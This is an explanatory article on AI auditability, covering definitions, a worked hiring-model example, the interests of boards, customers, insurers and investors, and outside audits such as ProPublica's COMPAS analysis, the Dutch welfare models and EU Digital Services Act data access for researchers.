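# AI auditability: what makes an AI system open to audit, who needs to audit it, and what explanations add

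## What it means for an AI system to be auditable

AI auditability is how far a given auditor can get accurate and relevant evidence to answer a given question about an AI system. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence to decide whether a stated claim is true, or whether a system or organisation meets a stated standard. Auditing developed around company accounts, where an accountant checks the books so that investors and lenders do not each have to. AI systems now help to sort welfare claims, loan requests and job applications, and people who were not involved in building them want a similar check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a well-known early example, in which the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, and found racial bias in it.

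An audit can take place even when a system is not auditable. A skilled auditor with plenty of time may still get no answer because nobody kept the records or because the organisation that has them will not hand them over. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both auditing and auditability from accountability, which it defines as working out whether a system complied with a policy and who was responsible if it did not. Accountability is the goal, auditability is the property of the system that makes this goal achievable, and auditing is the work of reconstructing events from trustworthy evidence. The paper is about AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email, but the same distinctions apply to simpler systems.

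Suppose a company buys a model to screen job applications. A software vendor (the developer) trained the model. The company (the deployer) uses it to score each application from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone who scores below 60 unless a recruiter steps in. The EU's AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use.

An audit is first-party if the vendor tests its own model, second-party if the company tests the vendor's model before paying for it, and third-party if an outside firm with no stake in the sale does the work. The label depends on whose work is examined, so the audit is also first-party when the company's internal audit staff check how its own recruiters use the scores. The International Organization for Standardization's definition, which appears in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, covers all of these, though under it auditors should still not be responsible for what they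 check. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is narrower and uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because each organisation does them its own way and partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation.

### Four definitions of auditability

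The official European definition of auditability comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) says that auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes". The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) describes it as a system's ability to undergo that assessment, and adds that this need not mean publishing business models or intellectual property. The definition is useful for identifying what to examine, but it doesn't specify who examines it or what they want to know. A vendor could fully satisfy it by showing its code, training data and design notes to one inspector, while the company that bought the model and an applicant the company turned down learned nothing.

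Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) based *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* on English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally examine how a public body reached its decision rather than whether the decision was right. They check whether it considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, whether there was any appearance of bias, and whether it handed the whole decision to somebody else. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues applied this approach to automated decisions in any sector and called it "reviewability". A process is reviewable when the people responsible keep targeted records at every stage, from commissioning the system through building the model and making decisions to any later investigation. For the hiring model, the records would include the minutes of the meeting at which the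 company decided to buy it, which nobody would find by inspecting the algorithm.

Reviewability also depends in part on whether the records suit their audience. Cobbe and colleagues call this audience the forum, meaning whoever has a claim to an account, such as a court, a regulator or the person who lost out. They warn against recording and disclosing everything, since this can overwhelm a forum with material it has no means of understanding.

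*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) makes the audience part of the definition of auditability. It defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain "accurate and relevant auditable artefacts", such as logs, design documents and test results, that answer the audit's specific questions. Its two industrial cases show why the audience matters. In the first, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits. The system's operators wanted to know how its average confidence for each kind of fact changed over time, while the agency's legal analysts wanted to know whether a particular run had completed. The second case was a platform that pooled health data. Outside analysts asked which software libraries a study had used, and the operators asked whether the platform had checked patients' consent, so a log of software libraries would have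 answered only the analysts' question.

In *Audits for Trust* (2025), Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, who study software for education, split auditability into three parts: verifiable claims about the system, evidence for or against them, and means of validation, such as a programming interface or monitoring tool that lets the auditor access and work with the evidence. The claims determine what kind of evidence the auditor needs, which in turn determines the tools. A system can fail on the third part if the right data exists but is in a database that no outsider can query.

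On either of these last two definitions, whether a system is auditable depends on who is auditing it and what they want to find out. This makes auditability harder to write into a rule. A government cannot list every future auditor and question, so the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires public agencies to "provide end-to-end auditability" and suggests measures such as documentation across the system's life and logs of changes. That is probably the best a general rule can do. But whoever draws up such a list has to guess which questions people will ask, and Fernsel and colleagues note that it is hard to foresee all of a system's uses before deployment, and therefore all the claims worth testing.

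### Three claims about one hiring model

The vendor and the company make three claims about the screening model, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Evidence that could not |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats men and women alike | Scores for many applicants, with their sex, and an agreed measure of equal treatment | One applicant's file |
| The model in use is the version that was tested | Identifiers of the model and its settings, from the test report and from the live system | Thousands of scores without version numbers |
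| Anna Weber's rejection on 4 March followed the stated rules | Her application as the model received it, her score, the cut-off that day, any action by a recruiter | Average results for all applicants |

None of the three is ready to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) counts a claim as auditable only when four things are settled before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that can be obtained and who writes them, and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

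"Treats men and women alike" fails in the same way until someone picks a measure. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in one quarter, and the model passes 300 of the men and 250 of the women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 25/30, or about 0.83. The American four-fifths rule, a rough test that flags ratios below 0.8, would not flag the model, but a rule requiring equal rates would. An auditor who submits pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's sex might get a third answer, because that test measures something else. People who use fairness tools can also adopt a measure without noticing. Waltersdorfer and colleagues cite a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular tools have the four-fifths rule built in, though it comes from US employment law and does not suit other countries.

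The version claim can be checked with much more routine evidence. Zhao lists a closely related claim, that the deployed agent is the documented one, among six that operators commonly make. To check it, the auditor compares the identifiers of the model and the controls around it in the records of actual runs with those the documentation lists as in force. In the hiring case, the cut-off is one of those controls. If the company lowered it from 60 to 55 after the test, the deployed system would no longer be the one tested, even if the model file were identical.

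Whether an auditor can check Anna Weber's rejection depends on whether the log keeps a handful of fields. Nian and colleagues prove a result about this, which they say is not deep. Let π be a rule that a machine can check and L the log. If the rule requires a field that is absent from every record that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥ ("undecidable"), and the auditor can conclude neither that the system complied nor that it broke the rule. So if the company never logs the cut-off in force, no auditor can check from the log whether any rejection respected it, even if the log has millions of entries.

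Claims about many decisions at once are harder to support than to contradict. If the company had said that every rejection in March followed the rules, one authenticated exception would contradict the claim under Zhao's decision rule. Supporting it would require proof that each rejection followed the rules and evidence that the records included every rejection.

### Auditability, transparency and explainability

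Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone checks it. Explainability is how far people can account for a system's outputs in terms they understand. Writers often conflate both with auditability, but each can occur without the others, as in the case of the hiring model.

Verma and colleagues point out that a system can be open to systematic, independent evaluation whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable, though both qualities help an auditor. Suppose the vendor publishes the model's design and a full description of its training data, but nobody can say why a given application scored 58 and the company keeps no record of its decisions. The system is transparent, but this doesn't help an auditor looking into Anna Weber's case. Suppose instead that the vendor publishes nothing, and each rejected applicant receives an explanation such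 as "two more years of experience would have changed the result". Nobody outside can check that explanation against the model. In a third arrangement, the public sees nothing and even the vendor's engineers can't explain individual scores, but an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can submit test applications and read the scores. The auditor can then test whether men and women are scored alike. The first two arrangements can also help an auditor, but with other questions.

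Fernsel and colleagues found that a system can offer plenty of transparency and explanation and still fall short on auditability. They studied a feature of Moodle, a widely used learning platform, that predicts which students will drop out of a course. The code is open source, the documentation is decent, and the platform logs its predictions and highlights the indicators that influenced them. The researchers drew seven claims about the system from the developer's statements and related publications. Only three were effectively auditable: that the software labels its predictions as AI-generated, that the people concerned can decide whether to use it, and that it complies with European data protection law. Auditing the last claim required analyzing the source code.

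A university would arguably care most about the other four: that the predictions are good enough, that the indicators behind them are valid, that the feature reduces dropout, and that it works equally well for students in different places and financial circumstances. An auditor would need test data to check the quality of the predictions, and none was public. Moodle has an evaluation mode, but it discards the individual predictions and returns little more than a summary accuracy score and its spread. Checking whether the feature works equally well for different students would require demographic data and access to a live installation.

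A claim can be auditable and still fail the audit. The researchers rejected the claim about marking AI predictions because users saw a warning that predictions were uncertain but no notice that an AI had made them. The claim about choice was only partly true, since administrators could switch the feature off but students apparently could not opt out.

### Outputs, processes and Power's objection

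NTIA describes an AI audit as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria". In practice, auditing performance and auditing process are different jobs. In an output audit, the auditor runs the model or collects its past results and measures them. In a process audit, the auditor examines the organisation, including whether anyone tested for bias before launch, who approves changes to the cut-off, and where complaints go.

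An output audit of the hiring model in March is evidence only of how the model behaved then. The vendor may retrain it in April, which is why Fernsel and colleagues think repeated audits are necessary after deployment. A process audit stays informative for longer, because an organisation with a working change procedure should also catch later problems. But the procedure can be exemplary while the model still turns good candidates away. Cobbe and colleagues lean towards process audits because, they argue, problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or an assumption someone made. To check whether irrelevant factors influenced a decision, a reviewer can examine the factors the designers chose, the training data, and the inputs and outputs for that decision, without understanding the model's inner workings.

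The best-known objection to auditing applies mainly to this second kind. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, set it out in the 1990s. Even *There is no such thing as audit society*, Maltby's critical reading of Power's 1994 paper, begins by granting its extraordinary success. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". The objection is roughly that auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they rely on its records and internal controls. The organisation learns which records count, produces those, and adjusts its work to make them easy to produce. After some years the audits come back clean because the organisation has become good at being audited, and nobody has measured whether it has become any better at hiring, teaching or caring for patients.

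Zhao's worked example shows this on a small scale. An imaginary firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the statement testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments, sent in March, under version 3 of one policy. The new claim is far better for an auditor, but it commits the firm to less. It no longer covers emails without attachments, and one approval may now cover a whole batch. An auditor still cannot check what the person understood when approving.

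A defender of audits can answer that some of this reshaping is intended. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build and run a system do not think to record what matters. If the vendor starts recording version numbers because it expects an audit, it has changed its conduct for the auditor's benefit, and customers are better off. Narrowing a claim is also less worrying when it happens in writing, as in Zhao's example, because a reader can compare the two statements and see what was removed. And an organisation finds it harder to make itself look better for an output audit when the auditor picks the test cases, because paperwork cannot hide a difference in scores between the paired applications.

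These replies seem good enough to justify auditing, but they do not fully answer Power's point. If the vendor knows that every customer will compute only the four-fifths ratio, it can tune the model until the ratio clears 0.8 and ignore whatever the ratio does not measure, such as how the model scores people returning from a long illness. Neither better logs nor a more independent auditor with the same checklist would reveal what the vendor had ignored. Someone would have to ask a different question, and the vendor would have to have kept the evidence needed to answer it.

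## Boards, customers, insurers and investors who rely on audits

A relying party acts on an audit's result without having done the audit. The hiring model has several with a contract or money at stake: the board of the company that uses it, the company itself as the vendor's customer, the insurers of both firms, and the vendor's investors. Unlike a rejected applicant, they can refuse to sign or pay until they see evidence, but they seldom collect it themselves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists internal teams, regulators, outside researchers and ordinary users among the groups that commonly audit AI systems, but not corporate customers, insurers or investors.

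### Boards and their internal auditors

The company's board has to decide whether recruiters may keep using the model, and within what limits. It needs to know whether staff follow the company's rules and whether anyone has looked for ways the model could go wrong. Directors can't check this themselves, so they ask internal audit.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for internal audits called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors assess the system before launch against the organisation's own declared principles.

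1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the product's requirements, look at similar systems elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which cover who could be harmed and how badly. They hardly touch the system.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing foreseeable failures so that the worst get tested first.
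3. **Artifact collection.** They work through a checklist of documents that should exist. These include a model card, which describes how a model was built and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes where the data came from. If something is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or write it themselves.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail in the ways they ranked highest, and chart each risk by likelihood and severity.
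5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers, and put everything in a design history file. The idea comes from medical devices, and the file should let someone reconstruct the main decisions later.

Raji and colleagues try the procedure on two hypothetical projects. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Its makers could retrain the detector on more varied faces, make the feature optional, and go ahead. The other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can end in a child's death. An audit of that tool might end with the project stalled or cancelled. The procedure sets no threshold for how equal a system's performance across groups has to be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that engineers will want one and leave it as a problem for the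 field, so a board that wants a clear answer has to choose its own threshold.

Insiders can examine training data and intermediate versions of the model, and can question the people who made the choices. An engineer can tell them why the team preferred wrongly rejecting good candidates to wrongly passing weak ones, which nobody could learn from the scores. Outsiders usually get much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs. The hiring company's auditors are insiders at the company, where they can interview recruiters and pull the record of cut-offs, but outsiders at the vendor, which holds the training data.

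Other people discount internal findings because internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with whatever they audit, as Raji and colleagues put it. Better methods or wider publication would not remove that shared interest. Raji and colleagues also warn that audits can turn into reputation management, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can happen at an AI developer, where managers with a launch date press the safety team to narrow its scope or sign off early. The discount should mostly apply to favorable findings, because a company's own auditors have no obvious motive to invent a problem, such as the model marking down older applicants.

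A board can reduce the problem by having internal audit report directly to it rather than to the managers who bought the model. If the auditors still can't get the evidence, the board can suspend the model, or let it run and record that the board accepted the risk.

### Customers, contracts and certificates

A customer deciding whether to buy or renew has narrower concerns than the board: whether this version of the model works on its own applicants, and whether the vendor will tell it about changes. The most useful evidence is a trial on the customer's own past applications and a test report that identifies the version. The best time to ask for both is before signing, when the customer can still decline.

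After that, the hiring company has whatever rights the contract gives it. An audit clause lets the customer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the supplier. If the clause grants only a general right to review compliance, the hiring company may get only a meeting and some policy documents. To help with the three claims in the previous section, the clause would have to require a version number with every score, notice before retraining, a test account for submitting paired applications, and records kept long enough to answer a complaint. A small customer may not be able to get these terms from a large vendor. It could have a recruiter read every application that scores below 60 to limit the damage, but it would then lose much of the saving that made the model attractive.

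Customers also send vendors questionnaires. The answers are the vendor's own claims, and a customer that doesn't check them learns only what the vendor was willing to put in writing. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared independent audit would spare each customer this work, which would help most where a customer has no AI specialists. According to the notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from a certification company and its audit partner, such an audit saves about 70% of the usual back-and-forth over questionnaires. Both guests' firms sell the audit, so this figure is best read as a sales estimate.

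A vendor may instead present a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which organisations run their AI work. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers and was released on 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) says that ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, so that certifiers are competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI.

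Such a certificate comes from a process audit, so it can give a customer some confidence that the vendor has a procedure for bias testing and follows it. It does not report the test result for this model or show that the customer is running the version the vendor tested.

The vendor may have built its screening model on a general-purpose language model from a large developer, in which case the customer's audit also depends on that underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Without that second audit, the customer can still do a partial check by submitting the same 200 applications every week and comparing the scores. A sudden shift would show that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether the new version had faults that those 200 applications didn't reveal.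 The customer also has no contract with the developer, so any right to ask would have to come through the vendor, whose own contract may not include one.

### Insurers

An insurer has to decide whether to cover the hiring company, at what price and with what exclusions. Until recently, many insurers covered AI risks without making that decision. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes years of "silent AI", in which ordinary liability and cyber policies covered losses involving AI because they did not exclude them.

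Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to their policies. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for three kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and officers when someone sues them over their decisions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion applies to any use or development of AI and to the policyholder's own procedures for AI. A director sued for approving the hiring model could be left without cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

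It is hard to tell whether any of this affects the hiring company. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the standard definition of generative AI, which includes any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer could argue that a screening tool built on a language model fits this definition, even if it only produces a number. But general liability policies mainly concern injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A job applicant's discrimination claim would more likely fall under employment practices insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and lists employment practices cover among the older lines that may still not mention AI. It relies on public material, not signed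 contracts, so it can't establish what an insurer would pay. The company may well be covered, but it might have to make a claim to find out.

It is also unclear how far the exclusions have spread. In July 2026 Insurance Journal interviewed a lawyer and a co-drafter of the standard forms, and neither knew how many insurers would use the forms. The lawyer expected quick adoption, but said that strict exclusions make a policy harder to sell. In October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (quoted in Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

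One reason for insurers to exclude AI risks is that they normally price a risk from past claims, and AI has few. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents, notes that systematic claim histories for agents don't exist. It uses cyber losses and software failures to estimate how much an incident might cost, but not how often incidents happen. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue that waiting for the data won't work. By their figures, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims come from systems that customers no longer use. They want underwriters to look at fresh test results, the safeguards in place, and any audit report the customer already has. Trout works for a company that sells this kind of insurance, but the argument seems sound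 for any product that changes faster than claims arrive.

Insurers worry most about a failure in a model that many of their customers share, and tests of one customer's system don't measure that risk. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of those models could bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once, which Leung and colleagues consider the clearest new problem in insuring AI. To estimate the possible loss, an insurer needs to know which underlying model each customer uses. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses caused by failures at these developers. The hiring company would then have no cover for failures in the underlying model, which is the part of the system it is least able to audit.

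Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), tries to tie insurance directly to audits. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. An accredited audit firm collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy based on this certificate, and that the certification included more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

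AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to testing what a system does. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers it useful evidence but advises buyers to read the report closely. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to submit, and the certificate may not cover the tools or model version a customer uses. Vendors can meet some of the controls on safety and social harm with documents alone. Zeltser's largest concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any certified agent that failed.

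The strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, since the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks. The reply also applies only to failures that lead to claims. If the hiring model wrongly rejects Anna Weber and she never finds out why, she won't sue, and the mistake costs the insurer nothing. An insurer therefore has good reason to look for expensive failures but much less reason to look for unfair ones that nobody notices.

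### Investors

Investors have to decide whether to put money into an AI company and at what price. For the screening vendor, they would want to know whether its fairness claims are true, because customers might leave or sue if they are not. For a large developer, they would also want to know whether its models are safe to sell and whether it could stop someone from stealing them.

Leading developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model's behaviour and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, these cards often omitted how a test was done and sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Evaluators focused on the models and looked much less at how companies made decisions about risk. An investor reading a system card usually can't tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

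An auditor with access to internal records could check this and also examine what system cards rarely cover, such as models the company uses only internally. A fund making a large investment can require such an audit as a condition of the deal. Someone buying a few listed shares has to rely on what the company publishes, and if that evidence is poor, can only pay less for the shares or not buy them.

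It is less clear that investors will ask for audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, which announces a new institute that promotes AI auditing, lists investor due diligence, insurance pricing and customers' purchasing rules as ways to create demand for audits. AIUC is among the institute's funders. But Brundage and colleagues say they don't know how much demand will come from investors. Their strongest argument for investors may be that one firm's accident can set back a whole industry, including safer firms, as they say the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows. If they are right, an investor in a careful developer has reason to want its careless competitors audited too.

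### Where their interests conflict

These parties would all like the hiring model to work, but they don't all want the same audit. If an auditor finds that the model scores people returning from a long illness eight points lower than similar applicants, the company wants every detail, including which version did this and how many people it affected, so that it can correct the scores and reopen cases. Its insurer could use the same details to raise the price, exclude claims about disability, or refuse cover. The law firm Fenwick notes that insurers may narrow AI cover through definitions and application questions as well as obvious exclusions. The company could therefore lose its cover by answering the renewal form honestly, or give the insurer grounds to reject a later claim by answering dishonestly. It might decide that it is safer not to commission such a thorough audit.

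Insurers could weaken this incentive by charging customers less once they have fixed a fault, so that finding faults saves them money. Trout and colleagues similarly want insurers to help customers with repairs and to set prices according to safeguards. It is much less certain that insurers will do this while they have so little data and can simply exclude AI from coverage.

Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit helps a company show that it took reasonable care. This works only if the company acts on the findings. If directors read the findings in March and the model was still running unchanged in June, the audit report and the board's own records would help applicants' lawyers argue that the company knew about the problem and didn't fix it.

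Customers and investors also need different amounts of detail. An investor comparing five vendors wants a short conclusion in a common format. A customer needs more, because a statement that the auditor found no serious bias doesn't tell it how to correct the scores it gets from the system. Vendors have trade secrets to protect and may prefer to give everyone a summary. Brundage and colleagues propose giving boards and executives the full report and outsiders a summary, which suits investors reasonably well. A customer would still need a contract that gives it the findings about the version it uses.

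| Party | Question | Minimum evidence | Route to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Do our staff follow our rules for the model, and which faults remain? | Internal audit report, with the logs and test results behind it | An instruction to internal audit; the vendor's contract for anything the vendor holds |
| Customer | Does this version work fairly on our applicants, and will we hear of changes? | A trial on its own applications, version numbers, and notice of updates, including to the underlying model | A trial before signing; an audit clause afterwards |
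| Insurer | How often will this system cause a loss, how large, and how many customers could claim at once? | Recent test results, a record of incidents, and the name of the underlying model | Application questions and conditions of cover |
| Investor | Are the company's claims about its models true, and could it face large hidden costs? | An independent auditor's conclusion, with its date and scope, about the company as well as its models | A condition of the deal for a large investor; a published summary for a small shareholder |

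## Researchers, journalists, affected people and courts who audit from outside

Anna Weber has no contract with the company that rejected her or the vendor whose model scored her. Neither does an academic who studies hiring software, or a reporter who has heard the same complaint from twenty people, so they can't make an audit a condition of a deal, as customers and large investors can. They have to use public records, test the system as ordinary users, or find a law that requires someone to hand over evidence.

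Outside auditors choose their own questions, while an auditor invited by a company works within an agreed scope. Companies rarely pay to find out what happened to the people they rejected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

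### COMPAS and its two error rates

COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions, none of them about race. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica's reporters instead used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with court and jail records by name and date of birth to see whom the police had arrested for a new offence within two years. They then counted the wrong predictions for each race, treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

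| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share scored 5 or more, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share scored below 5, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share arrested again, among those scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's case rested on the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe's researchers replied with figures like those in the last row. They argued that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that a higher-risk score was about as likely to be correct for a Black defendant as for a white one.

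Neither side had miscounted. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a fairness-checking tool that confirmed both claims. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why both can hold in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that is arrested again (the base rate), PPV the share of higher-risk scores that turn out right, FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly rates as higher risk. Then, for any group:

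FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for each of two groups. If half of the first group reoffends, its false positive rate is 0.47. If 40% of the second group reoffends, its false positive rate is 0.31. The false positive rates differ because the groups reoffend at different rates. While those rates differ, no redesign can equalize all three measures unless the tool predicts perfectly.

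The dispute was about which error matters more. A judge deciding how far to trust a score of 8 has reason to prefer Northpointe's measure, while a defendant who would never have reoffended, and who may stay in jail because of that score, has reason to prefer ProPublica's. The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the 51% overstates how often Black defendants reoffend, and auditors can't correct for this using the court records.

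An auditor hired by Northpointe might have checked only whether the scores predicted equally well, found that they roughly did, and stopped. ProPublica noticed the gap in wrong ratings because it started with the people the scores had rated wrongly. But it could not tell which of the 137 questions produced the gap.

### What reporters found inside two welfare models

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, got much fuller access to a model that Rotterdam had used to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Its reporters obtained the model and the data behind it through freedom-of-information requests, and published their findings with WIRED as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They read through the model's 315 inputs, built profiles of typical recipients, and tested how changing one characteristic at a time affected the model's score. Being a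 woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score.

The inputs also included caseworkers' impressions of the people they had met. Some of these inputs recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism counted the same. A reporter who had only records of who was investigated could not have found this. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, so any skew in how the city had chosen whom to investigate could carry over into the scores.

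Changing one input at a time shows what raises a score, but not how many honest people the city investigated as a result. Rotterdam's own audit office had warned of biased outcomes in 2021, before the reporters did, and the city suspended the model that year. The press investigation added the detail and let people outside the city government check it.

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 inputs to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look, and left out nationality and gender. The city cooperated with Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who told the story in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). With access to the code, the documents and the results of successive tests, they could follow the bias from one version to the next:

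1. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals.
2. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and in their tests most of that gap closed.
3. In a pilot on real applications in 2023, the gap opened the other way. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.
4. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

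Someone who saw only the second step would have passed the model. The reporters also spoke to a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which had advised the city against the project. Its members objected to the city treating people who asked for help as suspects, and a better error rate would not have addressed that objection. An auditor hired by the city to measure bias would probably have considered the objection outside the job.

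### Vetted researchers and Article 40

Academics can study patterns too large or too slow for a newsroom, such as how a platform's payments to its users affect an election. But they need data, and platforms have been withdrawing it for several years. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

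Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is an attempt to reverse this. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, which must also pay for a yearly independent audit under Article 37. The Weizenbaum Institute describes two kinds of access. One covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, in real time if possible. The other covers internal data, for researchers whom a regulator has vetted. A researcher in Brazil or Kenya can apply, as long as the research concerns risks in the EU.

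According to the European Commission (2025), researchers seeking access to public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. For access to internal data, researchers must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants to first consider whether public data would be enough.

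Researchers apply for internal data through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. That country is usually Ireland, which is responsible for 15 of 25 designated services by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's count. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Platforms also publish catalogues of their data and suggest ways of giving access, but under the European Commission's detailed rules these suggestions do not bind the coordinator.

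Platforms and researchers disagree about how precise a request should be. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear having to name a risk before they can look for it. Both concerns are reasonable. Under the earlier definitions of auditability, the auditor already has a specific question, but much outside research begins without one. The catalogues help somewhat because they show researchers what they can request.

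Two computer scientists and a lawyer from Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the data access portal opened. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the data was public but hard to collect, and some was internal, such as reported posts and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, say that the application was rejected on 19 February 2026 because it failed on five of seven counts. The applicants had not justified the amount of data and the period, proved their security arrangements, explained what they would publish, or said enough about their commercial independence. They had also not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language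 of the Irish regulator.

Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They think they should have prepared a legal case instead of something like a grant application, with their universities' lawyers and security officers involved from the start. They consider strict conditions reasonable for data this sensitive. But if a contract forbids researchers from sharing the data, other academics can't check the results. Article 40 could then produce findings that outsiders have to take on trust, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

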